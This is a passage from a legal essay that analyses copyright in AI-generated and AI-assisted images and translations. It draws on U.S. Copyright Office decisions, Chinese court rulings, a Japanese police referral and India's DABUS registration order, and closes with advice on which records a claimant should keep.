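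The Office reasoned that someone who starts with their own picture can foresee a narrower range of results than someone who starts with a prompt. But the rule does not depend on this, because an artist who has copyright in a drawing keeps it in the parts that remain after a machine redraws the drawing in three dimensions. Linn applied the same principle in *ABS*, holding that the record companies would keep their rights in the original recordings even if the remasters were new works.

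By this standard, the Board should not have dismissed the visible parts of Sahni's photograph just because the photograph was a separate work, since Kashtanova's drawing was also a separate work. If the building's outline and Sahni's framing are still recognisable in *Suryast*, he should be able to register those features and disclaim the brushwork and colours. How much of the photograph remains depends partly on the strength setting, because a high enough value could turn the building into swirls. An examiner can judge how much remains without knowing the setting by comparing the photograph with the output.

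Sahni's own statement about the brushstrokes and palette shows most of what he would have to disclaim, although IP & Media Law Updates suggests that this is unclear. His first application, which listed RAGHAV's contribution separately, came closer to an acceptable claim than his later request to appear as the only author. The Board was therefore probably right to refuse to register the whole picture, but its reasoning would also have excluded a narrower claim that the Office now accepts.

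Registering the visible parts would add little to Sahni's rights. Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* (2025) points out that an artist's protection in such an output overlaps with the copyright in the original sketch. Sahni could already enforce his copyright in the photograph against someone who copied its framing from *Suryast*. Neither copyright would stop someone from copying only the swirls.

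### Five outputs made with one click

Suppose a user gives an existing work to an AI program, presses one button and keeps the result. I have found no court ruling on any of the following five outputs, so the answers are inferences from the cases and the Office's rules:

| Output | What is new | Who chose it | What copyright protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharper, larger scan of a seventeenth-century portrait | Fine detail missing from the scan | The software | Nothing |
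| A restored silent film in the public domain | A cleaner picture and any added frames | The software | Nothing |
| A coloured version of a photograph from 1960 | The colours | The software | The original photograph, if its copyright has not expired |
| A transcript of a recorded lecture | Punctuation and any mistakes | The software | The lecturer's own words |
| A translation of a living author's novel | Nearly all the words | The software | What remains of the author's expression, such as the plot and characters |

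An upscaler can enlarge a scan of the portrait and predict the missing detail. Enlarging the scan from 600 by 800 pixels to 6,000 by 8,000 produces 100 pixels for every original one. The software may add threads to a lace collar that the painter never painted. That distinguishes the output from the photographs in *Bridgeman*, but does not help the user, because any correctly predicted detail is the painter's and no person created the rest. Choosing a sharpness setting would probably be as trivial as Sahni's choice of a number. If the user repaints the collar to her own design, she can claim copyright in the new collar, but not in the rest of the portrait.

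Allen's enlargements would likewise not have given him copyright in the details the software added, but he would have kept his rights in anything he had drawn himself.

Removing scratches from a film is close to removing clicks from a record, which the Copyright Office normally considers too mechanical for registration. Software can also make movement smoother by inserting new frames. If it turns 16 frames per second into 64, it generates three-quarters of the frames in the restored film, but the restorer does not choose what they show.

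A restorer who re-edits the film or writes scenes to replace lost ones has a much better claim to copyright. Cropping could also involve creative choices. In *Maljack*, someone adapted a film for a different screen shape by choosing which part of each shot to show, which cut 44% of the film. If a program automatically followed the nearest face instead, no person would be choosing which part of each shot to show.

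The 1987 decision covers films, but its reasoning should also apply to photographs. A user who lets a program choose the colours and then changes one dress from brown to green has probably done too little for copyright, because the Office does not register a work when the only contribution is a relatively small number of colours. If the user instead chooses dozens of shades for the skin, clothes and wallpaper, they could own the copyright in that selection.

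Historical accuracy makes the answer less certain. If she matches a soldier's jacket to one in a museum, she is reporting a fact about its colour. But the film companies also tried to match the actors' real colouring where possible, and the Office still accepted their colour selections as a whole. Copying some real colours should not defeat her claim if she had to choose many others.

An accurate transcript adds no more original expression than typing out someone else's novel. If a program writes "their" instead of "there", the error is unlike the slip of the hand in *Alfred Bell* because the user did not make it. Deciding where to put a few commas would rarely be enough for copyright either. However, an editor who cuts an hour-long lecture to two pages must choose which points and examples to keep, much as Westlaw's editors do. She may own her contribution if the lecturer permitted the abridgement,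 but the lecturer keeps the rights in the original words.

Translating a novel usually requires many creative choices, so two good translators would word most paragraphs differently. A machine translation can contain the same kinds of choices, but the user who runs the software has not made them. The original author still has rights in the result. In a similar example from the Authors Guild, a writer who asks a chatbot to change two characters in a story can still stop others from using everything that carried over.

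The lack of a new copyright therefore matters little to a novelist who has her own book translated by machine, because a pirate who sells the translation also copies her plot and characters. It matters much more to a publisher that uses a machine to translate a nineteenth-century Russian novel, because anyone may copy both the original and the English text.

If the publisher pays a translator to rewrite 3,000 of the book's 10,000 sentences, it may own the creative changes in those 3,000, provided the translator transfers the rights. A rival could copy the other 7,000, but would have to work out which ones they were. It could run the Russian text through the same system and look for matching sentences, but this would not be reliable if the system had changed or gave different translations each time. The publisher's best evidence of what the translator changed would therefore be a copy of the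 machine translation saved before the translator started work.

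## AI pictures before courts and authorities in Asia

In 2023, a court in Beijing held that a user owned the copyright in a portrait made from prompts. *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin, 2025) describes the decision as the first Chinese ruling on copyright in AI-generated images. The U.S. Copyright Office last refused to register Allen's picture that same year.

### A portrait at dusk

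The plaintiff, Li, made the portrait with Stable Diffusion in February 2023 and posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu as "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze". A few days later, a blogger named Liu used it to illustrate a poem about love and peach blossoms. Liu's copy no longer had the watermark with Li's user number. Li sued for 5,000 yuan and a public apology.

In the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), the judges described a video in which Li repeated the steps:

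1. Li downloaded two free models made by other people, one for realistic Asian faces and one for girls in traditional Chinese dress.
2. Li's prompt asked for an ultra-realistic colour photograph of a "japan idol" with black eyes and reddish-brown braids, outdoors in the hour before sunset. A second prompt listed things to avoid. Li wrote its opening words, which ruled out paintings and cartoons, and copied all the rest from an online forum.
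3. Li set the picture's height, the number of steps and the seed, 2692150200, and generated a first picture.
4. Li then changed the weight of the second model, lowered the seed by one, and added words such as "cute" and "coolpose", generating a new picture each time. Liu had used the last of these.

The judges accepted that Stable Diffusion had drawn most of the lines and colours. They still found the picture original because Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the layout through the settings, and then revised both. Li had learned by experiment that a square format tends to produce a close-up, and a 2:1 ratio a full-length figure.

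The court excluded "mechanical" results, which come out the same whoever follows the formula, as Southco's part numbers did. During the trial, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. The judges inferred that other people would have made different pictures, so Li's was not mechanical. They did not discuss how much of the second prompt Li had copied.

Li won 500 yuan, about $70, the lowest sum the statute allowed. Liu had argued that such pictures were nearly worthless and showed that an online seller offered more than 12,000 of them for 9.9 yuan. The court also ordered Liu to post an apology for at least 24 hours, because removing the watermark had violated Li's right to be named as the author.

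### The artist's own will

The Beijing judges and the U.S. Copyright Office both compared an image generator to an artist who works for a client, but drew opposite conclusions. The Office reasons that someone who writes a prompt, like a client, contributes only ideas. The judges agreed that the client is generally not the author, but their reason was that a painter has a will of their own and makes choices and judgements that the client did not. Current AI models have no free will and are not legal persons, so the judges considered Li the only possible author and the model a tool that Li used.

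The U.S. Copyright Office and the Beijing court disagree about the details of an AI picture that the user did not choose. The Office considers that these details have no author and that anyone may copy them. The court in effect credited them to Li, the user, because nobody else could claim them.

This is the weakest step in the judgment. A machine may be unable to be an author because it lacks free will, but that does not show that Li decided how the face or the folds in the clothes would look. The court reached its view partly because it wanted copyright to encourage people to create with new tools, and the presiding judge later gave the same explanation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese court's landmark decision recognising copyright AI-generated image benefits creators*. That may be a good reason for lawmakers to protect such pictures, but it does not show who made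 the choices in this one.

Li's demonstration in court showed that the settings affect the picture, but not that Li could foresee how. Even lowering the seed by one produced a new picture, and hardly anyone would call that a creative decision.

Li had a reasonable claim to the combination of braids, evening light and pose, although each is common in portraits. Liu had copied the whole picture, so the judges did not have to decide whether someone could copy only the parts Li had not specified.

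### Butterfly chairs and a cat pendant

Another Chinese court, in Changshu, protected an AI-generated picture in the "half heart" case. Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) contrasts the two rulings with at least four refusals by the U.S. Copyright Office.

A court in Zhangjiagang became the first in China to refuse copyright protection to AI pictures on March 19, 2025, according to China Law Insight. A designer named Feng had used Midjourney to make pictures of three butterfly-shaped children's chairs that seemed to be made of jelly. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that she posted them with her prompt, hoping to interest furniture makers. The prompt specified little more than a cute pink butterfly shape, jelly and glass textures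 and a light background.

The next January, a man named Zhu posted a photograph of a real transparent chair based on her pictures, and later began selling the chair. Feng demanded 200,000 yuan. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China* reports that the judge asked for a demonstration of how the pictures were made, and that the same prompt produced a completely different result. The court found too little human input in the pictures. According to PYMNTS, the court relied partly on this randomness and said claimants must document their process and show that the AI was merely a tool.

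The short prompt was a good reason to reject Feng's claim, but Feng's failure to repeat the picture in a demonstration was a poor one. Being able to repeat a picture is good evidence of where it came from, but little evidence of how much of it the user chose. A photographer, for example, cannot repeat a picture of a leaping salmon. Li could repeat the portrait because Stable Diffusion let Li fix the seed, and anyone else who entered the same settings would have got the same picture.

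In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court announced that it had rejected a copyright claim by a man named Zhou. He said he had made a picture of a crystal cat pendant with an AI system and shared it in a group chat, and that a company he had worked with used it in its advertising. The company replied that it and Zhou had chosen the material and prompts together. Zhou had kept no record of his prompts. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains that he tried to re-create the picture during the lawsuit with a function that writes a description of a finished image. The court held that this did not show how he had originally made the picture, and an appeals court agreed.

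One of the judges, Wang Yanjie, advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and successive versions, and to record what they selected and changed. She explained that generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts have to check in each case whether the user contributed anything original.

### Has the law become stricter?

*Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), calls the later rulings stricter. Courts do demand more evidence, but the pendant case did not change the legal test. The judges in *Li v. Liu* had also said that each case depends on its facts. Li's video was a re-creation too, but it used the original prompts and settings and ended with the disputed picture. Zhou had nothing comparable, so the court was only applying the earlier ruling. The Zhangjiagang court went further by counting randomness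 against the user, which would exclude many Midjourney pictures that *Li v. Liu* seemed to cover.

A Shanghai ruling from November 2025 is harder to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*, although it concerned prompts rather than pictures. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) describes six sets of Midjourney prompts for jellyfish, koi and other subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. Someone else had entered identical prompts and got similar pictures. Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026) explains that the plaintiff claimed copyright in the prompts to try to stop the use of those pictures. The court held that such unstructured lists were only ideas.

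Li's prompt was also a list. If a list of subjects and styles contains only ideas, typing it into Stable Diffusion does not turn it into expression, and the picture's originality has to come from the settings and revisions. A court could avoid the conflict by finding that Li's prompts and settings together determined enough of the picture, but the Beijing judges did not measure how much of it they determined.

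Chinese practice was still unsettled on September 2, 2026, when MLex's *Chinese court sets layered originality test for AI copyright protection* (2026) reported that another court had developed a structured test for originality. Five days later, the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes. ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) lists copyright among the subjects of their 24 articles. All the rulings above predate the guidelines.

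### Twenty thousand prompts in Chiba

In November 2025, police in Chiba, near Tokyo, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly using someone else's AI-generated picture as a book cover. The OECD's *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (2025) calls this the country's first such case.

The picture's creator made it with Stable Diffusion in August 2024 and told police that he had entered more than 20,000 prompts, including detailed instructions and revisions. Automaton's *Japan's legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works* reports that the police based the referral on this statement. Under guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, whether an AI-generated image qualifies for copyright depends on several factors together, including the amount and content of the prompts and the number of attempts.

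A referral shows only that the police thought the picture had copyright. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) says that no Japanese court had yet found copyright in an AI output, and that a prosecution could produce an important precedent.

The obvious objection to counting prompts is that it rewards labour, like the sweat-of-the-brow theory that *Feist* rejected. An unattended script could send one unchanged prompt 20,000 times. The number of prompts also matches the outcomes poorly. In the video, Li reached a protected picture on the fourth attempt, while the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register Allen's, which took 624 prompts.

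The Japanese guidance can be read differently, because it also mentions what the prompts contain. A prosecutor would have to compare the creator's instructions with the picture, and might find that only 30 of the 20,000 mattered.

### The person who causes the work

India's Copyright Office ruled on AI authorship on August 31, 2026, after Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* there too. This time he named another of his systems, DABUS, as the author.

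In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), the Registrar, Unnat Pandit, considered creativity and authorship separately. He found the picture original because nobody had shown that it copied an earlier work, and because its arrangement of shapes and colours was at least minimally creative. He did not think a person had to choose every element.

Under section 2(d)(vi) of the Indian Copyright Act, which resembles Britain's section 9(3), the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler argued that DABUS was the immediate cause. Pandit answered that the author had to be a legal person, and that Thaler himself had caused this picture because he had built and configured the system, trained it with his own photographs and descriptions, and started the process. Merely owning or designing a system would not make someone the author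 of everything it produces.

Unlike the American courts, Registrar Pandit found that there was a human author, Thaler, and offered him the chance to name himself as such. Thaler refused to do so without official recognition of DABUS, so the application failed.

Nanda and Subramanian (2026), in *Originality Without Authorship*, object that Pandit quoted American cases about a "mastermind" with creative control, then credited Thaler for starting the process. They are right that starting a process is different from having creative control over it, and Thaler had said that DABUS determined the final image by itself. But Pandit had explained that the American cases were only aids. The test in the Indian statute is who caused the work, and causing it may require less than creative control.

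Nanda and Subramanian raise a deeper problem with the finding on originality, asking whether random variation inside a computer can count as judgement. Judgement matters because India's Supreme Court held in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, a case about edited court judgments, that copyright requires some skill, judgement and creativity, not just labour. Pandit avoided the question by looking for creativity in the picture and for a person behind the process, without requiring, as an American court would, that the creativity come from that person.

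Thaler used no prompt, and Pandit limited his ruling to this application. Someone who types a short prompt into Midjourney arguably causes the resulting picture more directly than the company does, so Indian law could give copyright to users who would get none in the United States. But Pandit also relied on Thaler's photographs and his work on the system, which most users could not match.

Thaler has appealed. The Delhi High Court asked the Registrar for a response on November 26, 2026, and will hear the case again in March 2027, according to Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*.

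### What a claimant should keep

The Chinese rulings, the Japanese guidance and the Indian order suggest that a claimant needs the following:

| Country | What the claimant has to show | Useful records | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Personal choices that shaped this picture | Original prompts, settings, successive versions and edits | A prompt written from the finished picture |
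| Japan | Creative instructions, though no court has set a test | Prompts and outputs that show what each revision changed | A large number of prompts |
| India | A minimally creative picture that the claimant caused | The inputs and settings, and proof of who started the process | Owning or designing the system |

Software can now write a plausible prompt for any finished picture, so a claimant's own notes may not convince a court. Dated logs kept by the company that runs the system are harder to fake. Rerunning the original prompt with the same seed can also help, but only while the same version of the model is available. A claimant who sues two years later may find that the company has withdrawn that version, and will then need the pictures saved at each stage.
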